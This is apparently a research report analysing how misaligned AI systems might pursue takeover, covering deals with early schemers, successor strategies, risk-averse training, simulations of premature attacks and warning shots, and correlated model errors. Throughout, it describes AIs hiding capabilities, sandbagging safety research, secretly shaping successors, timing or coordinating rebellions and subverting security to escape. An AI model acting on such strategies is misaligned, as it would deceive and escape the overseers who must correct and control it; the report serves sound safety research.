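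*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities through which AI agents could hold assets. AIs that want resources would then have a reason to acquire them where courts can see and confiscate them. The paper acknowledges the worry that this would give a misaligned AI resources it couldn't easily get otherwise, and so lead it to turn on humans sooner. It argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means.

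### Leaving matters to a successor

An AI that is too weak to take over might hope that a *successor*, a later AI that replaces it, will do so instead. Julian Stastny and colleagues consider this possibility in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

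This plan helps the present AI only if its successor takes over (or prepares the way for a later AI to do so) and also wants to do something for its predecessor. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, the plan has a 4% chance of working. The two AIs might have similar aims, but developers could make this less likely by changing the training data between models. The successor might reward the earlier AI for its help, but the two can't agree on this in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet.

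The present AI could also try to influence its successor's training. Stastny and colleagues doubt this would go well, because the company had already failed to give the present AI the intended aims, and the AI would have to do better in secret and with less feedback. Aligning an AI is therefore another skill that weak feedback makes hard to learn, which would hold back the misaligned AI. The AI might also not have worked out its own aims well enough to pass them on.

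But misaligned aims could spread without any AI arranging it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants are at a disadvantage because they give some of their resources to humans. Suppose they give up 10%, and monitors detect misaligned variants half the time and confiscate 30% of their resources. The misaligned variants lose 15% on average and die out. If the monitors confiscate only 15%, the average loss is 7.5%, and the misaligned variants spread. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they detect a smaller share of misaligned variants as misalignment becomes more common, so past a tipping point the misaligned variants take over.

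### Deals with misaligned AIs

A misaligned AI with poor prospects might accept payment to help humans. In the deal Stastny and colleagues describe, it would help its developer make later AIs safe. It might report security holes, stop doing deliberately bad safety research, or show that it can hide its reasoning. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the AI, since AIs can't own property or enforce contracts. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

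Both sides could gain from such a deal. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of taking control of everything. Humans offer it 2% of future resources, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will keep their promise. The offer is then worth 1.6% to the AI, which is more than the 1% it could expect from attempting a takeover, so it should accept if it values resources in proportion to their amount. If its help cut the risk of a later takeover from 20% to 15%, the share that humans could expect to keep would rise from 80% to about 83%, even after they gave the AI its 2%. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half of everything, which is why the proposal focuses on earlier and weaker AIs.

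*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides what humans could buy from an AI into evidence of misalignment, useful work and a promise not to attempt a takeover. Humans can check some evidence immediately, but may not know for years whether the AI has kept its promise. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying an AI something for admitting it is misaligned and more for compelling evidence, because a confession alone won't convince sceptics.

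The developer also has to make the deal at the right time. While the AI is weak, the developer may be able to control it without offering it anything. Once the AI is strong enough to take over, the developer may be unable to offer it enough. If AI improves very quickly, the time between these two stages could be short.

### Why opponents fight when a bargain would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have shared. Let *p* be the first side's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be each side's losses from fighting, as fractions of what they are fighting over. The first side should accept any share greater than p − c₁, and the second should be willing to give up as much as p + c₂. Since both sides lose something by fighting, they would always both prefer a range of settlements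 to war.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and that in the conflict the AI would lose 2% of the world's resources and humans 20%, whoever wins. The AI should accept any offer above 8%, and humans should be willing to give up as much as 30%. If the AI wrongly believes that its chance is 40%, it will demand at least 38%, and no deal is possible. An overconfident AI is therefore harder to make a deal with, while an AI that doubts itself will accept less.

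Fearon gave three reasons why rational opponents might still fight, and Redwood Research applies them to AI. One is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. An AI might exaggerate the danger it poses to get a better offer, or hide its abilities to avoid tighter controls. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* presents a model in which humans decide whether to halt an AI based partly on evaluations, and a capable AI does better by appearing less capable.

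Another reason is that the two sides may want something they can't divide, as with the status of Jerusalem. Fearon thought such cases were rare, and the Redwood authors agree.

The most serious obstacle is that neither the AI nor its developer can be sure the other will keep its promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment *credible* when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. Once an AI has revealed its aims, its developer could retrain it and keep the money. The AI could break its promise once it became strong enough to rebel. Better ways of making binding promises would help, but an AI could also use them to commit itself to carrying out threats.

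An AI that doubts humans will keep their side of a deal needs a larger offer. If its chance of takeover is 10% and it thinks humans are only 50% likely to deliver, the offer must exceed 20% of everything. But a larger offer may be harder to believe, and a single company has no authority to promise part of humanity's future.

An AI has special reasons to be suspicious of a deal, because its developer controls almost everything it reads, can train it on false documents and may offer it fake deals as a test. The taxonomy suggests that an AI used for AI research would at least know how hard particular evidence is to fake, because its job would require it to understand the methods for faking it. But researchers also give AIs false beliefs to test them safely, and better methods for doing so would make honest offers less believable. Even an AI that saw money arrive in its account could fear that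 humans would take it back. The taxonomy therefore favours payments that the AI can verify and use quickly.

### When a small payment is enough

An AI would accept much less in a deal if it were *risk-averse*, meaning that it would take a smaller sure gain to avoid a gamble. Risk aversion makes a gamble less attractive even to an AI that knows the odds exactly, so it differs from self-doubt, which lowers the AI's estimate of its chance of winning.

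Suppose an AI's satisfaction with a share *x* of the world's resources is √x. Having everything is then worth 1, and having 1% is worth 0.1. A 10% chance of everything is also worth 0.1, so the AI would be equally happy with a sure 1%. An AI whose satisfaction was proportional to its share would want 10%. If the risk-averse AI thought humans were only 50% likely to hand over the promised share, it would need an offer of 4%, compared with 20% for the other AI. But this risk aversion wouldn't help much against a very powerful AI. With a 90% chance of success, it would want 81% even if it trusted humans completely.

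Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be far more risk-averse than this. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), their main example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

A few hundred dollars gives this AI nearly all the satisfaction that any amount of money could, so it has little to gain from taking the rest of the universe. Suppose it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it for cooperating. An offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate. If it thought the chance of payment was only 49%, no sum would be enough, so humans would gain more by being reliable than by offering more money.

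An AI can also be too risk-averse. It might steal $10 because it was 99% sure it would get away with it, instead of working for a larger payment it was less sure of receiving. And an AI that was nearly certain it could take over would rebel, because humans could hardly make payment seem more certain than that. The proposal works best on AIs with real doubts about their plans, which are the AIs the optimistic argument predicts.

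*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could create such preferences. The researchers wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, to behave as though that description were always in their prompt. The training didn't include the kind of multiple-choice gambles used in the main tests.

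Even so, the models did about as well on those tests as models that had trained on them directly. When the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with between 46% and 57% for models that had trained on the original format. The two Gemma models showed no advantage. The larger one was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

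All four models also became more likely to prefer quick rewards. This might reduce an AI's interest in a takeover that would take years, but it would also make payments that a foundation would make in the distant future less attractive.

These were imaginary choices about money, and nobody can safely test how an AI would act on a real chance of world domination. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that risk aversion learned on small gambles may not extend that far. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them said he was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were good enough to try. So the defence depends on risk aversion carrying over from short, repeatable tasks to a one-shot decision, and optimists doubt that strategic skill carries over in this way.

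A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* raised the separate problem that people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence an AI provided under a deal.

### Supporting a pause

An AI that expects to lose its position to a successor could try to delay the successor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, discussed a related possibility in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), which concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AIs keep building better AIs. He argued that if AIs became good enough strategists, they might see that the process was too dangerous because they weren't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to control the result. They might then persuade humans to pause it, or help them do so.

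Dai intended this for people who are fairly confident that AIs of about human ability will be aligned but worry about what those AIs will build. He warned that if the AIs are misaligned, the effort could help them take over more easily. This complicates the optimistic argument, because the weakness that makes a misaligned AI less dangerous may also prevent an aligned AI from recognising a danger and warning people about it.

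He thinks strategic competence is like philosophical competence because reality gives little or no feedback on either, and developers have to rely on human judgement. But he thinks strategy may be considerably easier to teach, because the aim is clearer and lower-level strategy provides a starting point. Forethought later interviewed him about whether AIs' wisdom, including their strategic competence, must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

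One of Dai's readers objected that plenty of people already understand the danger and still can't coordinate a halt, though he expected AIs to have more influence. He thought that in most cases where AIs managed to refuse to improve themselves, they would do it by taking over first. He also worried that companies would train their AIs to underestimate the risks. Another reader guessed that an AI could improve itself a lot without endangering its own aims.

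A misaligned AI might support a pause for selfish reasons. In the waiting table, an AI with a 30% monthly risk of losing its aims or position has at best a 10.5% chance of takeover. If a pause cut that risk to 5% a month but also slowed the growth of its chance of success from 5 percentage points a month to 1, its best chance would rise to about 12%. For an AI with a 10% monthly risk, the same pause would lower the best chance from 21.5% to about 12%, so that AI should oppose it. An AI's support for a pause is therefore weak evidence that it is aligned, because it may only want to avoid being replaced by a successor.

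## Simulations and arguments: overconfident AIs, warning shots and catastrophic mistakes

A misaligned AI that doubts its own plans may wait or make a deal, while one that overrates them may attack before it is ready and lose. Many people hope such a failed attack would be a *warning shot*, meaning an AI's failed or limited harmful act that alerts people to a larger danger. The failures of AIs with poor judgement would then protect humans from later AIs with better judgement.

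### The first of a thousand attackers

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, tested this idea with a simple simulation. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took his title from a video of an online game. A player called Leeroy charges at a group of monsters before his team is ready, and gets everyone killed.

The simulation has 1,000 hostile AIs, each secretly preparing to attack humanity. An AI needs 10 years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. None of them knows this, so each estimates how long it needs and attacks once that much time has passed. The estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds are between 8 and 12 years.

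Most of these AIs are fairly good judges, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. In titotal's runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. Year 4 is three standard deviations below the average, and only 0.135% of estimates are that low. But with 1,000 AIs, the chance of at least one such estimate is 1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

The average date of the first attack depends on how extreme the most extreme estimate is likely to be. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

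m(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The bell curve is symmetrical, so the smallest draw is on average as far below the mean as the largest is above it. The expected date of the first attack is therefore 10 − 2 × m(n). Each AI has an even chance of estimating 10 years or more, so the chance that no AI attacks early is (1/2)ⁿ.

| Number of AIs | m(n) | Expected first attack | Chance that no AI attacks early |
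|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | year 3.5 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1.54 | year 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | year 8.3 | 12.5% |

The timing of the first attack depends as much on how widely the estimates vary as on the number of AIs. Cutting the number of AIs from 1,000 to 10 delays the first attack by about 3.4 years. Keeping all 1,000 and halving the standard deviation of their estimates to one year delays it by about 3.2 years.

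AIs that understood this could allow for it, as a careful bidder at an auction assumes the highest bid is probably too high. But for the first attack to come on time on average, all 1,000 AIs would have to add about 6.5 years to their estimates. A typical AI would then wait until year 16 or 17, and its developer might replace it long before that. titotal accepts that some AIs might wait until they are nearly certain of success, but expects others to act despite poor odds because they are running out of time.

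### When better AIs arrive later

In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation time an AI needs falls from 10 years for the earliest models to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, too early for the best AIs to prevent it. The attacking AI had underestimated the time it needed by a median of 7.6 years.

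titotal also found a case where the AIs win. He spread the releases over 50 years, with the preparation time falling from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation from 10 years to 0.1. An early AI that underestimates by 30 years still plans to attack only in year 70, while one released in year 50 is ready in year 51. When he cut the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, because the same mistake now led to an attack in about year 40.

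So early AIs give a warning only if takeover looks achievable to them. If it looks hopeless even to the most overconfident, they keep waiting until a much better AI arrives. titotal thinks this is unlikely, and points out that people would at least have more time to discover the plots. He also concedes that his argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, which he doubts will happen.

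### Copies that make the same mistake

The simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent. But a developer may run a million copies of one model, and only a few companies make the best models. Suppose that part of each AI's error is common to all of them and the rest is its own. If ρ is the common share of the variance, an AI's estimate in years is

10 + 2 × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

where Z is the same for every AI, Zᵢ differs from one AI to the next, and both come from the standard bell curve. The common part moves every estimate by the same amount, so only the individual part can put one AI ahead of the rest. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to work out such cases from the independent one. Here the expected first attack is 10 − 2 × √(1 − ρ) × m(n). For 1,000 AIs this gives:

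| Common share of the variance | Expected first attack | Years until a typical AI attacks | Chance that no AI attacks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | year 3.5 | 6.5 | practically zero |
| 50% | year 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | year 7.9 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 99% | year 9.4 | 0.6 | 37% |

Warning shots are less useful when the AIs' errors are correlated, because the first attacker is better prepared and people have less time to understand what happened and respond before the others are ready to follow. At 90% correlation, people have about two years, compared with more than six when the errors are independent.

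These are averages, and a shared error can move every estimate a long way. At 90%, there is about a one-in-six chance that it delays all the attacks by 1.9 years or more, putting the first in about year 10 or later, and an equal chance that it brings them all forward by at least that much, putting the first in about year 6 or earlier. The estimates may also be wrong on average. If training made every model overrate itself, as most tests suggest, humans would face many AIs that attacked before they were ready. If it made them all too cautious, as Claude Opus 5 usually was when it scored its own programs, the first attack could come from an AI that had been ready for years.

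Nobody has measured how similar AIs' errors about takeover would be, but their errors on other questions are very similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions that had already been resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

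The 0.77 probably exaggerates how much bad judgement the models share. Spiro defines a forecast's error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 60% would have perfectly correlated errors even if 60% was always the right probability.

Newer models' forecasts are also similar. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus contest. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar answers, while Grok 4 differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used four different models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Asking the same model again helped little.

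Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. I would therefore put more weight on the lower rows of the table than on titotal's original case, at least for copies of one model. Copies can still reach different estimates if they have different information, for example if one works inside a bank and another inside an army.

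*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that if the first advanced AIs are misaligned and nearly identical, they could agree to wait for the best moment and rebel together. No AI would have to rush for fear of being replaced, because its replacement would probably want the same things. A critic replied that humans are also very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate. The critic also expected AIs to try smaller deceptions first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money, which would give people a warning.

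titotal doubts that AIs could coordinate because a few irrational ones would be enough to destroy trust among the rest. This works for a thousand different AIs from a thousand different projects. It is much less convincing for a thousand copies of one model, which could predict one another fairly well.

Another participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over. If AIs become good at deception and self-assessment first, none will try to take over until it is likely to win, so the first attempt will probably succeed. This could happen even if all three abilities improve gradually. Current evidence on self-assessment supports titotal's argument, since even leading models have badly overrated their chances. But developers want to improve self-assessment for ordinary commercial reasons.

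### Would people learn from a failed attack?

A failed attack makes people safer only if they notice it, agree on what caused it and do something effective. Suppose they have an 80% chance of noticing it, and a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the next two steps. Then only one attack in five would lead to effective action. If the outcome of each attack were independent, the chance that at least one of five attacks led to effective action would be 67%. But a government that ignored the first attack because it feared losing a race with a rival would probably have the same reason to ignore the next.

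Getting people to agree on what happened may be the hardest part. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warnings have already failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. Discussion of the piece quotes the writer Gwern making a related point about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved strangely in 2023. He writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company can easily fix. People disagreed in this way about the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One of METR's investigators called it a major warning shot, while a cybersecurity professor called it cheating.

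An incident is more convincing as a warning when it has no innocent explanation. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives the example of a model that subverts security measures in a way that makes sense only if it is misaligned and trying to escape. However, an AI with poor judgement may not produce such clear evidence, because a badly planned escape can look like a malfunction. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also predicts that warnings will be unclear. It compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is the cause.

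People can also agree on the cause and still do little. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, points to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, but governments did not agree to ban this research worldwide. Soares thought a ban should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few scientists wanted the research and governments often paid for it.

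Critics replied that governments did respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Y2K computer bug, that they track dangerous asteroids, and that the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. titotal adds that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

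I think the critics show that strong action is possible, but it can also be misdirected. Within two years of the September 2001 attacks, the United States had invaded Iraq, which had no part in them. After an AI attack, a government might decide that it needed a more powerful AI of its own. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* looked at possible pandemics, military incidents and attacks on infrastructure, and concluded that quite plausibly no warning shot would lead to an adequate response. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues for preparing because the response could be good or bad. Officials who decide in advance what they would count as a warning and how they would respond are less likely to explain it away or panic.

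A clumsy attack could even reassure people. In titotal's simulation, the first AI to attack is by definition the worst judge of its own readiness, and it has typically done only a third of the preparation it needs. Anyone who judged the other 999 AIs by it would greatly underestimate them. titotal thinks this is a problem only if there are few hostile AIs, because people would understand the danger after several attacks of increasing strength. He adds that one failure might panic other AIs into attacking before they are ready, to get ahead of a crackdown.

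### Defences that have only beaten weak attackers

People who share Yudkowsky's view accept that foolish AIs may start wars and lose them, and that this may give people more political will and more time. But they say these early victories would not test humanity's defences against an AI clever enough to attack only when it was sure of winning.

Early victories over misaligned AIs might also leave the most dangerous ones in place. If overconfident AIs attack and lose, the patient ones remain, and people who believe they have solved the problem would still have to face them.

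The reply proves less than it seems to. If an AI that could plausibly win a war does nothing hostile, that is some evidence that it isn't hostile, though it could also be waiting. Defences can also improve between attacks. titotal's condition for humans to win is that takeover becomes harder faster than AIs become more capable. That might happen if equally powerful safe AIs kept watch and outnumbered rogue ones a thousand to one, or if governments enforced a ban on advanced AI. The first scenario requires the watching AIs to be trustworthy, and defeating a weak AI doesn't show that they are.

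### Catastrophe without takeover

So far in this report, a failed attack has counted as a success for humans, but such an attack could still kill a great many people. In a story by titotal, an AI that is supposed to develop perfume tries to make a supervirus instead. The virus doesn't work as planned, but the outbreak kills several thousand people.

An AI that plans too poorly to take over may still be able to cause a disaster, because disasters usually need fewer steps. If a takeover plan has twenty steps and any failure ends it, an AI with an 80% chance of success at each step succeeds only about 1% of the time. But if the fifth step is to release a virus, the AI has a 33% chance of releasing it. Weak strategic skill therefore protects much better against permanent loss of human control than against mass death.

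titotal notes that an AI that valued control of the galaxy highly enough might attack on odds of a million to one. He doubts that such extreme AIs will exist, but less extreme ones could still reason in a similar way.

AIs could also cause a disaster without meaning harm. One of titotal's examples is a military drone that mistakes people playing paintball for enemy soldiers and bombs them. If this happened near a tense border, the other side might think the attack was deliberate. Participants in RAND's exercise first suspected China when AI agents attacked Los Angeles, so a clumsy attack by an AI could start an unplanned war between humans.

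Shared errors would make this worse. Suppose two rival governments each ask an AI whether the other is about to attack, and both AIs tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, as Spiro's three models did. Each government prepares for war, and each AI then treats the other side's preparations as evidence that its forecast was right. A second opinion from another company's model might contain the same error.

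### An overconfident builder

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, is more worried about a mistake by an AI that wants to help. He argues that people will probably use early powerful AIs to build superintelligent ones. If the early AI is overconfident about its ability to make its successor safe, it could build one that neither it nor anyone else can control. He thinks this may be more likely than an AI scheming in secret, because overconfidence is a common human trait and AIs learn from human writing.

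Overconfidence could also be harder to detect than a hidden goal. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might reveal such a goal, but an overconfident AI isn't hiding anything. It believes its plan is safe and would keep saying so if questioned further.

Small errors of this kind add up if each AI builds the next. Suppose each AI in a chain of ten gives its successor a 99% chance of being safe, when the real chance is 90%. The whole chain would have about a 90% chance of being safe by the AIs' estimates, but the real chance is about 35%. Wei Dai's hope that capable AIs might call for a pause depends on their noticing such a gap.

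The main objection is that an AI capable of building a superintelligence would learn to correct its overconfidence. Research involves thousands of decisions about which ideas to pursue, and an AI that was always too sure of itself would waste its time on dead ends. After being wrong a few times, it could lower its estimates. The critic who made this argument considered overconfidence a minor fault of "hypothetical stupid AIs" and irrelevant to the risk of human extinction.

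Hua's defenders answered that very successful people are often badly calibrated, and that an AI may be slow to learn from its mistakes and still be able to do something dangerous. One put the chance of this at perhaps 30%. Training that reinforces every action in a successful attempt might teach a model that whatever it does is right. If a model said it could not safely continue, companies might make the problem worse by retraining it until it agreed to go ahead.

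The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critic meant overconfidence on all subjects, and accepted that an AI might predict poorly where it had little data. Making a superintelligence safe is one such subject, because an AI may not learn whether its successor is trustworthy until the successor has enough power to betray it. An AI could therefore be well calibrated about programming and still be far too confident about safety. The mathematics experiment is a bigger problem for the critic's view, because GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident even in a field with plentiful feedback.

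Hua suggests training AIs to reason like careful scientists, and measuring progress by how well they forecast real events. He worries that there won't be enough forecasting data, and that an AI could learn to forecast elections accurately while still overrating its own work. A reader thought there was plenty of data, since an AI could also forecast the course of a patient's illness, the result of a clinical trial or whether a code change would make a program fail. Forecasting the effects of code changes is closest to what Hua wants, because the AI would be predicting the results of its own work.

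Better calibration would have a drawback, because a misaligned AI that knew its limits would be less likely to make an early attack that warned people. Hua is suspicious of any argument for leaving AIs overconfident, since that would mean letting people die in small disasters in the hope of preventing a larger one. He proposes getting some of the same evidence more safely by training a model without one of the usual safety steps and seeing whether it starts talking about hacking into its developer's servers.
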